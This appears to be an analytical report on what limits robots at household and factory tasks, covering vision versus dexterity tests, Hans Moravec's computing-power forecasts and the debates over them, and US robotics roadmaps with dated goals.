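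Robots had done only parts or simpler versions of the jobs lower in the table. With plugs and sockets in the open, one robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. No robot had attempted the whole job inside a PC case, where cables bend and there is little room for a hand or a clear view. Figure's humanoid could load a dishwasher and start it, but it did not handle cutlery. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot held one type of plank in place while a person did all the screwing. Some robots could grill meat or make a sandwich, but no general robot had made pasta or a salad.

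Rivière and Denain concluded that transfer was the main bottleneck. Most companies had trained a robot for one task in one setting and then filmed it there. For example, when Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door on video, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock. On an unfamiliar door, it would have to find the keyhole and see which way up it was. A robot can therefore succeed in a demonstration despite a weakness in its vision.

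### The robot Olympics

Using a key was one of 15 challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025 as the "Humanoid Olympic Games". He chose tasks that he thought current methods would fail at, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, including spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan.

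In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), robots did chores with an average success rate of 52%, which is too low for use in a home. Counting partial progress, they got 72% of the way through on average. The company adapted a model based on π0.6, using less than nine hours of demonstrations for most of the tasks.

### Factory trials since February

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that humanoid robots had sorted car parts with 96% success on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robots, Apptronik's Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car required. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands.

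The setting was harder than a laboratory, but the 96% is difficult to interpret. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line was moving. If the figure applies to each bracket, all ten brackets in a tray would be right about two thirds of the time, unless the robot corrected its mistakes, as it sometimes did.

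Another humanoid, with wheels instead of legs, moved storage boxes in a Siemens electronics factory for more than eight hours. It made 60 moves an hour and succeeded over 90% of the time, as The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reported in April.

Neither factory job is on Epoch AI's list. The closest task is sorting packages, which Rivière and Denain rated "validated in lab" because they knew of no real-world use. The factory trials would justify "pilot deployment" for humanoids that sort or carry a limited range of parts. The trials give less reason to raise the rating for sorting packages, because that job includes padded envelopes and plastic bags as well as boxes. Both robots also fell short of the 99% reliability in Epoch's definition of warehouse picking.

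Robots have made progress on two household jobs, but not enough to change the jobs' ratings. In February, no robot had shown that it could close a rubbish bag. Google's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, controlled a robot that tied one successfully 44% of the time, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. In March, Physical Intelligence introduced a form of memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. Cleaning a kitchen requires such memory, but the robot must also be able to handle whatever dishes and leftovers are there.

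### Driving the robot through its own cameras

One way to test whether a robot's cameras and hands are good enough for a task is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot and sees only what its cameras show. If the person succeeds, the cameras supply enough information and the hands can do the task, so the robot's failures when it works alone must come mostly from its software.

People can already use remote-controlled robots to fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms. A commenter in the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* argues that if a program could control the same robots as well as a person does, making them would immediately become very profitable. Others reply that human workers are still cheaper for many jobs, which a successful teleoperation test does not change.

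In an early demonstration at Stanford around 2008, people remotely controlled a two-armed robot called PR1 as it tidied a living room and emptied a dishwasher. The developers wanted to show that the mechanical parts were good enough for housework and that robots still lacked the software. Films of the demonstration showed persuasively that the arms were capable enough, but they don't give a success rate.

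The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a competition that ended in November 2022, was a much better test. The teams built the robots, but judges drove them after only a short training session. Each judge sat in a separate room and saw the course through the robot's cameras. The ten tasks included picking out a heavy canister, using a power drill and finding a rough stone by touch. Four teams completed all ten. The judge driving the University of Bonn's winning robot finished in 5 minutes and 50 seconds.

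Cameras from 2022 therefore gave the judges enough visual information for a varied set of tasks. But the Bonn robot also passed forces back to the judge's hands, so its success doesn't show that cameras alone are enough. The surgeons are better evidence for that, because they stitched tissue for two decades with almost no feeling of force. However, their cameras and instruments were made for surgery.

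Companies run a weaker version of the test whenever they train a robot from demonstrations. According to Scientific American, someone drives Physical Intelligence's robot through each task hundreds of times before the robot learns it. These sessions show that the arms and grippers can do the task. They test the cameras only if the operator sees the task solely through them, and operators often stand next to the robot.

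In 2024, Stanford researchers introduced Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels. It cooked a three-course meal with a person at the controls, but working alone it cooked and served a shrimp in only two of five attempts. The arms were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The cameras might, because the operator stood behind the robot and could look straight at the pan, while the robot alone had only its cameras.

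### Giving the robot the true scene

A perfect-perception test replaces the robot's own estimate of the scene with the correct one. If success rises from 60% to 80%, vision errors caused half of the failures, at least in that experiment. The test is easy to run in simulation, where the simulator records the position of every object.

In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of requested positions without dropping it. In one set of trials with the real hand, markers on the block gave its position almost exactly. In another, software estimated the position from three ordinary cameras. Markers tracked the fingertips in both. The hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row with markers on the block and 11.5 with the cameras, but with so few trials the difference could be chance. In simulation, with the block's true position, the median was 50, the maximum allowed.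 Differences between the simulated hand and the real one therefore reduced the number of turns far more than errors in vision did.

Several later experiments, all of them simulated, make similar comparisons. Some supply only part of the true scene.

| Experiment | Task | Success with the robot's own vision | What the robot received | Success with that help | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
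| Chaplot and colleagues, 2020 | Finding an object in a home | 54% | The correct label for each pixel | 73% | 41% |
| HomeRobot, 2023 | Finding an object, fetching it and putting it down | Under 1% | Correct object outlines | About 15% | About 15% |
| Sarowar and Kim, 2026 | Grasping one object | 79.1% | The object's true pose | 85.6% | 31% |
| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | A benchmark of 120 manipulation tasks | 75.8% | Depth, calibration and vision tools | 82.8% | 29% |

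In the two experiments from 2026, better visual information removed just under a third of the failures. Errors in vision caused a similar share of TiPToP's failures on a real arm, 19 of 55. Vision can account for a much larger share when the task requires little manipulation. In the searches of real homes in 2022, depth errors caused five of the best system's six failures.

In HomeRobot, correct outlines raised the success rate by a factor of at least 15 but removed only 15% of the failures. The failure figure alone understates the importance of vision. With poor outlines, the robot rarely got far enough for its other weaknesses to matter, and those weaknesses still made most attempts fail once the outlines were correct.

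When a task needs several things to go right, the gains from fixing each one separately can add up to less than the gain from fixing them all. Suppose vision works in 80% of attempts and the hand works in 70%, independently. The robot then succeeds 56% of the time. Perfect vision would add 14 percentage points and a perfect hand would add 24, but fixing both would add 44. The other 6 points come from attempts in which both fail. Fixing only one would not make those attempts succeed, so no experiment can attribute their failure to vision alone or to the hand alone.

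The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a Stanford contest, offers a way to apply the test to whole household jobs. In 2025, entrants had to get a simulated two-armed robot to do 50 of them. One track gave the software access to any information in the simulator, including the exact position of each object. The standard track supplied camera images, depth and the outlines of objects.

Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak took first place in the standard track with a controller built on π0.5. According to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*, it completed 12.4% of the jobs on the final test. With partial credit, its score was about 26%. Entrants in this track did not have to measure depth or separate objects, two of the main problems in robot vision, yet the winner still failed at most jobs. Vision could still have been a cause, since π0.5 normally works from colour images and the winning controller may have made little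 use of the depth and object data.

The simulated robot itself can do such work. For the 2026 contest, Stanford supplied 20,000 demonstrations of 100 household jobs, which people had recorded by controlling the robot remotely. The demonstrations lasted about six minutes on average.

In *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, Ticong (2026) reports Stanford's AI Index finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. The 12.4% success rate in this simulation means a failure rate of 87.6%, so the AI Index figure probably describes the simulation rather than robots in people's homes.

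### What the two tests cannot separate

A person controlling a robot contributes an understanding of objects and practised control of movement as well as eyesight. Someone who sees a drawer stop halfway, for example, will guess that a spoon has jammed it, push the drawer back and try again. When a person succeeds at a task and the robot's software fails, the software may have misread the image, or read it correctly but chosen a bad movement.

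A failed teleoperation test is even harder to interpret, because the operator may have failed due to a delayed picture, awkward controls or lack of practice. A program with the same cameras might still succeed.

The perfect-perception test removes errors in interpreting images, but it also supplies facts that the robot's cameras could not have recorded, such as the shape of the back of a mug. If the robot does better in the test, it may have needed a better view rather than better software. The true positions also leave out an object's weight and how slippery it is. A network like π0.5 has no input for a list of exact positions, so engineers would have to change and retrain it, and would then be testing a different controller.

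Changing only a robot's instructions can help separate failures of understanding from failures of vision or dexterity. In an early experiment with π0.7, a newer Physical Intelligence model, a robot succeeded at an air fryer task 5% of the time. After about half an hour spent improving the explanation of the task, it succeeded 95% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup*. The cameras and hands had been good enough from the start, though the early failures might easily have been blamed on them.

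Control can also limit a robot's performance. Anthropic found that general AI models manipulated objects far better when they supervised a trained vision-language-action model than when they moved the robot directly. The trained model did even better unsupervised, although the strongest general models helped with tasks it could not do alone. In Apple's tests of AMP1, by contrast, a general model outperformed the specialised ones but was much slower. How much control limits a robot therefore depends partly on how much time the robot has.

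### Hands, touch, training data and reliability

People disagree about what limits robots most. In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says that robots' "brains" probably limit them more than their bodies, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives more weight to hands, touch, energy use and repairs. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, two researchers from Physical Intelligence agree with Cotra that the problem is a lack of intelligence rather than hardware. Their company sells robot intelligence, so they have an interest in that answer.

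The Olympic tasks test hands fairly directly. Physical Intelligence's robot could not do two of the gold-medal tasks because of its gripper, which was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. Better vision would not have solved either problem. But Holson had expected several other tasks to require many-fingered hands or a sense of force, and he concedes in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* that the company did them with "pure vision and pincer grippers".

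A robot hand with more fingers can perform worse if the software can't control it well. With Gemini Robotics 2, a robot with two-finger grippers had a 74.2% success rate at general picking and placing, while robots with many-fingered hands had success rates of 32% on a task with a dustpan and 40% on one with a ziplock bag. Part of the gap may be due to differences in how hard the tasks were. Humanoid Guide reports that Google still considers many-fingered manipulation challenging.

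The same hands unscrewed a light bulb with 92% success but screwed one in with 36%. The robot can unscrew a bulb by gripping it where it is, but to screw one in, it has to line up threads that the socket hides from the camera just as they meet. The case for touch sensing is strongest for hidden contact like this. But a bulb already in its socket is also easier to hold straight, so the results don't show how much a touch sensor would help.

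The best evidence about training data comes from another Physical Intelligence experiment. The company trained a standard model, which had already learned from images and text, on the Olympic tasks without the earlier training on other robot tasks that π0.6 had received. It succeeded at none of them and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the full system. What the model had learned from images and text was therefore not enough. But the earlier robot training may have improved vision as well as movement, by teaching the network which details in an image matter for controlling a hand.

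For the same reason, poor transfer is partly a vision problem. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make Physical Intelligence's robot fail. The first two mainly change how the scene looks, while a new sock may also stretch differently. Changes in appearance made the controllers in ActiveArena less successful, but π0.5's results in unfamiliar rooms suggest that more varied training data can make up for much of the visual difference between homes. But such data is expensive to collect, and Holson estimates that each step towards working more generally takes about ten times as much data.

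Even a robot that sees and moves well may not be reliable enough to work unsupervised. To go from 96% success to 99.9%, it has to eliminate 39 of every 40 failures. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, one Google DeepMind manager expects the last 4% to be difficult, and another says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones.

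Some of the rare failures will be visual, such as when a bracket reflects a lamp in an unusual way, and others will come from worn parts. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow stops working. Such a robot would not be economically viable, however well it could see.

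## Forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart needed 10 to 15 minutes of computing for every metre it drove, and he concluded that robots saw badly mainly because their computers were too slow. If so, a forecaster could estimate the computing power needed for vision, then extend the trend in computer prices to predict when a fast enough machine would be affordable. Moravec made forecasts of this kind from the 1970s to 2008. He was roughly right about computers but far too optimistic about robots that do housework.

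### From the retina to the brain

Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a small step such as adding two ten-digit numbers. To put a brain on the same scale, he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation:

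1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS.

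1,000,000 × 10 × 100 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec checked the estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured the fraction.

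The essay also lists what robots could do with camera images at different speeds:

| Computer speed | Visual ability |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a complex patch of grey shades |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is partly an extrapolation. At 10 MIPS, programs took about an hour to find objects in a bin, so a computer a thousand times faster would take about four seconds. But a computer fast enough for a demonstration may be much too slow for dependable work. Moravec's 2008 *Scientific American* article "Rise of the Robots" mentions a $1,099 laptop that ran at about 10,000 MIPS. In 2015, half the teams in Amazon's first picking contest still scored no points.

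### How the forecast date moved

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimates changed:

| Period | Instructions per second to match a brain | Basis | Expected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | A million linked microprocessors in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | The retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
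| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | The retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Between the last two rows, Moravec multiplied the required speed by ten and divided the price by ten. His forecast date hardly changed, because the price of computing had started to fall faster.

He recalls that by the end of the 1970s he expected a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years, if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories did. He leaves out one of his boldest forecasts, from his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which suggested that the gap could close in ten years and that machines might equal people "by the next decade".

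The later dates come from extrapolating the growth of computing power. In 2003 Moravec put personal computers at about 1,000 MIPS, which was 100,000 times too slow to match the brain estimate. Closing that gap would take 16.6 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. At those three rates the gap would close in 2020, 2028 or 2036. If the brain estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only 3.3 doublings, or about three to seven years, so even a very rough estimate is good enough for this method.

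He also based a forecast on evolution. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that pace, they would match the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry in 35 years, by about 2038.

The hardware forecast has held up well. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card, less than $1,000 in 1998 money, that could do about 80 trillion calculations a second. That is close to 100 trillion (10¹⁴), although the card reaches this speed only on work that it can split into thousands of parallel parts.

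### The robots that were due by now

Moravec expected useful robots to arrive before computers matched the power of a human brain. They would come in generations, with abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a person. His dates vary from text to text. In *Robots*, Moravec (2000) expects mapping vacuum cleaners around 2005 in the summary but in 2010 in the list of milestones. An undated version of *Robots* adds household robots with arms in 2015. Both versions put "universal robots", able to do most simple chores, in 2020, as does his 2003 article. His 2008 article puts them in 2010, just two years after its publication. It updates a 1999 article, so the date may be left over from then.

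| Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial markets for robots that see in three dimensions | 2005 | Too early. Moravec's own company, Seegrid, had sold about a dozen robots by late 2007 |
| Vacuum cleaners that map the home | 2010 | Correct for mapping. Models that also emptied themselves arrived in 2018 |
| Household robots with arms that do several tasks | 2015 | Wrong. They were still mostly experimental in 2026 |
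| Universal robots for most simple chores | 2010 or 2020 | Wrong on both dates |
| Robots as competent as larger mammals | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Human-level robots | 2040 | Not yet due |

The 2008 article lists vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish among the simple chores. Robots now vacuum homes and make some deliveries, but by Rivière and Denain's ratings, they still could not reliably take out the rubbish in early 2026.

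Moravec also raised his estimate of the computing needed for navigation as computers improved. In a 2003 article, he wrote that 1,000 MIPS, about what a personal computer then had, would be enough to guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar places. A 2008 article in Scientific American put the requirement at 10,000 MIPS, which personal computers had reached by then. Both articles compare the required computing power to that of a guppy's brain, but the first gives the brain's weight as 0.01 grams and the second as 0.1 grams.

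The abilities also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec forecast. He expected the first universal robots to follow fixed programs, the next to learn, and only the last to reason abstractly. In 2026, general AI models could work out which toy was "the largest" and direct an arm to it, but none of the nine models in the November humanoid test could put laundry into a washing machine.

Moravec was more successful at predicting how robots would learn. In his 1998 essay, he expected large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to train on big collections of examples under human supervision. Engineers would then copy the results into many robots. Companies now train most robot vision networks roughly this way.

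### Doubtful steps in the calculation

Hanson, Sandberg and others (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned several steps soon after the essay appeared.

One problem is that the calculation starts with detecting edges and movement, which are only the first steps in seeing. Recognising a cup takes far more computation per pixel. ResNet-50, a standard image-labelling network from 2015, needs about 4 billion multiplications for an image 224 pixels square, or about 80,000 per pixel. At that rate, labelling million-pixel images ten times a second would take 8 × 10¹¹ multiplications a second, which is 800 times Moravec's figure for the retina but less than 1% of his figure for the brain. His figure for the brain is therefore easily large enough to include recognition, at least of this simple kind, even though the calculation doesn't count it.

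Scaling up from the retina is less certain, because Moravec assumed that other brain tissue does about as much computing per gram. In *Ripples and Puddles* he argues that neurons elsewhere seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, replied that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimised, so it may be a poor sample. Moravec agreed that it was unusual, and said this could make his estimate too high or too low.

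The estimate depends heavily on whether the retina is scaled up by volume or by number of neurons. By the essay's figures, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10¹² instructions a second, a hundredth of the result from volume. Sandberg made a similar comparison and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small, but a smaller ratio would make it too large. Sandberg's other method, which counts signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, gave 10¹⁶. Moravec's measurement of the retina is also doubtful. The 2008 article describes it as 2 cm across, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres, more than three times the area of a disc that size. Correcting this would reduce the estimate for the brain by the same factor.

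These disagreements span a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. That would move the hardware date by only 13 years if computing power doubled every year, or 27 if it doubled every two years. The more serious weakness is the assumption that good programs appear soon after the hardware does.

### Were faster computers or better ideas missing?

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of AI, thought the field lacked ideas. Moravec recalls that McCarthy considered existing computers sufficient and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy held this view for decades. In *What is artificial intelligence?* he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

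McCarthy's view is hard to defend for vision. A 1-MIPS computer that receives a million-pixel image ten times a second can execute only one instruction for every ten pixels, so it can't read the whole image. It could execute ten instructions per pixel if the image were 100 pixels square, but a cupboard handle across the room would then be too small to see. His view is easier to defend for abstract reasoning, which does not have to start with millions of measurements.

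Moravec's best evidence was a long period in which researchers' computers barely got faster. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers got cheaper computers and more of them, but each still ran at about 1 MIPS. The speed available to a single program then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Over the same years, robots began to drive long distances and map office corridors. In 1995, a car called Navlab V crossed the United States with a 25-MIPS laptop, driving itself more than 95% of the time.

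The economist Robin Hanson, another of the commenters, suspected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, speech and image analysis, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they knew that speed limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster computers might not help with those.

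Hanson also asked whether it would make sense to dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest if computer speed determined the rate of progress. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers, each with an ordinary workstation, would reach human-level AI in year 20. If the same budget paid for only ten researchers, they would have enough computing power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error by then. He accepted that speed alone was not enough, although he still thought it determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the time.

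The breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 supports parts of both views. Researchers trained the winning network on two graphics cards made for computer games, which together could do about 3 trillion calculations a second. The basic learning method had been known since the 1980s, but computers had been too slow to use it on this scale. Researchers had also lacked the 1.2 million labelled photographs, which faster computers would not have supplied.

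### The dispute over what Moravec predicted

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses Moravec's forecast as a cautionary example. He imagines a conversation in which the Moravec of 1988 predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky objects that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make the forecast unreliable.

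In reply to Yudkowsky, the essayist Gwern disputed this version of the prediction, arguing that the 1998 essay dates only the arrival of cheap hardware and leaves open how long the software would take. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised a failing forecast between 1988 and 1998. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, called this suggestion uncharitable and quoted Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. In it, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to catch up by 2030. Christiano took this to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between those dates, with wide uncertainty.

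The passages quoted from the book support the defenders, since they give dates for hardware and don't predict human-level AI in 2010. But Moravec forecast more than hardware. His 1998 essay opens with the claim that AI progress keeps pace with researchers' access to faster computers, and his later articles give dates for robots. The 1978 article also shows that he once expected human-level machines much sooner.

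Supercomputers reached 10 trillion operations a second, Moravec's 1988 estimate of what a human-level robot would need, earlier than forecast. Moravec reports that several had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech did so in 2004 with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers costing about $6 million, although Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached it. Human-level robots did not follow, so that much computing power was not sufficient to produce them.

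The argument then turned to how much of AI's progress came from hardware. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, pointed out that computing power had grown by many factors of ten and the number of researchers by only a few factors of ten, and he concluded that computing power deserves the most attention in a forecast. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers can still keep finding better methods. Christiano gave a comparison from computer chess that shows why the question is hard to settle. Modern software would have cut the computing cost of winning the 1995 world computer championship by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of far more than 1,000. But old software could not have reached the playing strength of 2015 at any realistic speed, so by that measure software mattered more.

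In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra combined several estimates based on brains and evolution with trends in computing, and forecast human-level AI in the 2050s. That date now looks too late, whereas Moravec's forecast for robots was too early. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra's forecasts of spending and computing prices were close, but that she had expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year when the real figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that the effective computing power available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference of more than 200-fold over five years. Both Moravec and Cotra forecast hardware better than they forecast what people would do with it.

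### A robot's computer in Moravec's units

It is hard to say whether robots now carry as much computing power as Moravec thought a brain had. For the Jetson AGX Orin, the robot computer from the stereo comparison, the answer depends heavily on what counts as an operation.

| Operation counted | Orin's speed per second | Compared with 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation with 8-bit numbers, at the advertised maximum | 275 trillion | 2.75 times as fast |
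| Calculation with 32-bit numbers on the graphics processor | About 5 trillion | A twentieth |
| General instruction on the main processor | About 0.05 to 0.08 trillion | Less than a thousandth |

An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, far too few for the ten-digit numbers in Moravec's definition. The advertised maximum also assumes that half the multiplications in a network are by zero and that the chip can skip them. The last row is an estimate that assumes 12 processor cores running at 2.2 billion cycles a second, with two or three instructions per cycle. This estimate is the closest to what Moravec meant by MIPS. It gives the Orin 50,000 to 80,000 MIPS, which is between Moravec's estimates for a lizard and a mouse.

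No row is right for every purpose. Finding edges is mostly simple arithmetic on pixel values, which a graphics processor can do in parallel, so the general-instruction figure understates how well the Orin could imitate a retina. Nobody knows which kind of operation best represents the rest of the brain. Sandberg warned in 1998 that MIPS depended heavily on the test and the type of computer, and this problem is much worse now that most of a robot's calculations run on specialised chips.

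Comparing memory instead of processing speed gives a different result. Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, store about one byte each, or 100 trillion bytes in total. He noted that computers typically had about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so a 100-million-MIPS machine would also have about 100 trillion bytes. The Orin has at most 64 billion bytes, about 1,600 times less.

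In 2008 Scientific American published a test of Moravec's main assumption. If robots still lacked some human or animal skills after their computers had enough power to match a whole brain, something other than computing power must be missing. Robots still lack many such skills, but the test can't settle the matter while the same computer equals nearly three brains by one measure and less than a thousandth of one by another.

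### Does computing power limit robots now?

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much computation went into training 26 models for robotic manipulation, all tested on real robots, and fitted a trend to the 14 that had been among the largest of their time. On 6 August 2025 this trend was about 1% of the trend for the largest AI models of any kind. Many of the strongest robot models came from companies that also trained much larger models, so Epoch AI concluded that something other than access to computing power was holding robots back, probably a shortage of robot data and perhaps the robots' hardware.

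The 1% figure is approximate. At the upper end of the 90% range for the robot trend, the gap would be about 20-fold instead of 100-fold. The researchers left out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because they could not estimate the computation well enough. The conclusion about data came from conversations with robotics experts and public comments rather than from the computing figures.

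More computing helps when other resources grow with it. Sartor and Thompson (2024) combined results from 327 papers and found that robot models improve with more data, larger networks and more computation. Michael argued in 2026 that smaller models could already identify objects and interpret commands well enough for robot work, so a new leading AI model did not usually lead to a better robot model.

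The agents of late 2026 complicate both findings. Epoch AI counts all the computation used to train any network that affects a robot's actions. By that rule, the gap disappears when Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra controls a robot, because each was trained with roughly as much computation as the largest models. In Apple's real-robot trials, AMP1, which worked through such a general model, succeeded about twice as often as the better of two specialised models. Very large-scale general training can therefore make up for some of the missing robot data.

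Training is only part of the computing a robot needs. Moravec's forecasts were about the computer that runs the robot, and its speed is still a limit. The most accurate stereo programs are slow on the Orin, and AMP1's arm doesn't move for most of a trial while the model computes.

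## Research roadmaps with dated goals

Research roadmaps start from the jobs people want robots to do, rather than from computer prices as Moravec did. Researchers list the abilities those jobs require and estimate when each could be ready. American roboticists led by Professor Henrik Christensen published national roadmaps in 2009, 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024. The 2013 edition is the most useful for checking the method, because its goals for perception, manipulation and driving were set for 2018, 2023 and 2028.

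### From workshops to dates

About 120 people from industry and universities produced the first edition of the US robotics roadmap, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2020). More than 160 worked on the second, *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013). They met in five workshops, on manufacturing, healthcare, service robots, space and defence. The workshops brought together academic researchers, companies that use robots, and managers of government programmes.

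Each group began with applications. In one manufacturing example, a firm with five employees gets a request for a head-controlled joystick for a quadriplegic wheelchair user. A robot fetches the material, runs the machines and has the joystick ready by early afternoon. The group used such examples to derive "critical capabilities", including perception in surroundings not arranged for the robot. It then set milestones for 5, 10 and 15 years and listed the research they would require. The service group says its chapter came from a brainstorming session, and gives no calculation or poll to support its dates.

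Later editions were also based on workshops. For the Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024), the organisers first collected about 120 short papers and used them to choose whom to invite.

Europe's robotics industry also worked backward from products, but added a survey. For EUROP's *Robotic Visions to 2020 and Beyond* (2009), technology experts judged in two rounds what would be possible in 2010, 2015 and "2020+". Because "2020+" has no end date, forecasts for it can never be shown to be late, which makes them harder to check than the American 15-year goals.

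### The goals of 2013

| Ability | By 2018 | By 2023 | By 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognise, locate and search for hundreds of objects in clutter | Follow events and human activity in changing scenes, so as to learn from people and cooperate with them | Combine several senses to work for long periods among people and novel objects |
| Mobility and manipulation | In laboratories, cross level floors, open cabinets and move objects from a limited set | Climb stairs, clear obstructions and recover from some failures | Work fast and without collisions in completely new, changing places |
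| Hands | Simple hands grasp robustly | Hands with ten or more joints do some dexterous manipulation | Hands with nearly human touch sensing handle factory objects dexterously |
| Driving | Any modern town with clearly lit and marked roads, about as safely as a person | Any city and unpaved roads, as safely as the average human-driven car | Anywhere people can drive |

The first two rows come from the service chapter and the last two from the manufacturing chapter. The target of hundreds of objects was ambitious in 2013, when the space chapter still listed working with a library of more than 100 known objects as a major challenge. The later perception goals first add movement and then, by 2028, require a robot to keep adapting its perception by exploring and interacting with people.

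The manufacturing chapter also has perception milestones. Robots were to see well enough for batch production by 2018, for small lots such as wheelchair frames by 2023, and for one-off products, including spacecraft, by 2028.

Oddly, the driving goals for 2023 required cars to be as safe as the average human-driven car, while those for 2028 only required them to be safer than a car driven by someone with less than a year's experience.

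### Five years or several decades

The two chapters disagree about driverless cars. The manufacturing group expected that within five years cars would drive themselves safely in any modern town with well-marked roads, and would outperform people at parallel parking, emergency braking and getting through construction zones. The service group wrote that "we are still decades away from the fully autonomous automobile".

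The service group may have used "fully autonomous" to mean a car that can go anywhere, which is much more than driving in well-marked towns. But the manufacturing group expected cars to do that too within 15 years. Or the sentence may have been out of date. The same page calls Heartland Robotics a new start-up, although the company had renamed itself Rethink Robotics in 2012 and appears under its new name in the manufacturing chapter, so part of the page is probably left over from the 2009 edition.

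Driverless cars had "far outpaced" the 2013 predictions, according to UC San Diego's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016). That was fair for the "decades away" prediction, but the five-year goal in the same document was still unmet. A few months earlier, Christensen, Okamura and colleagues (2016) had written in *Next Generation Robotics* that the cars relied on detailed maps and could not cope with bad weather.

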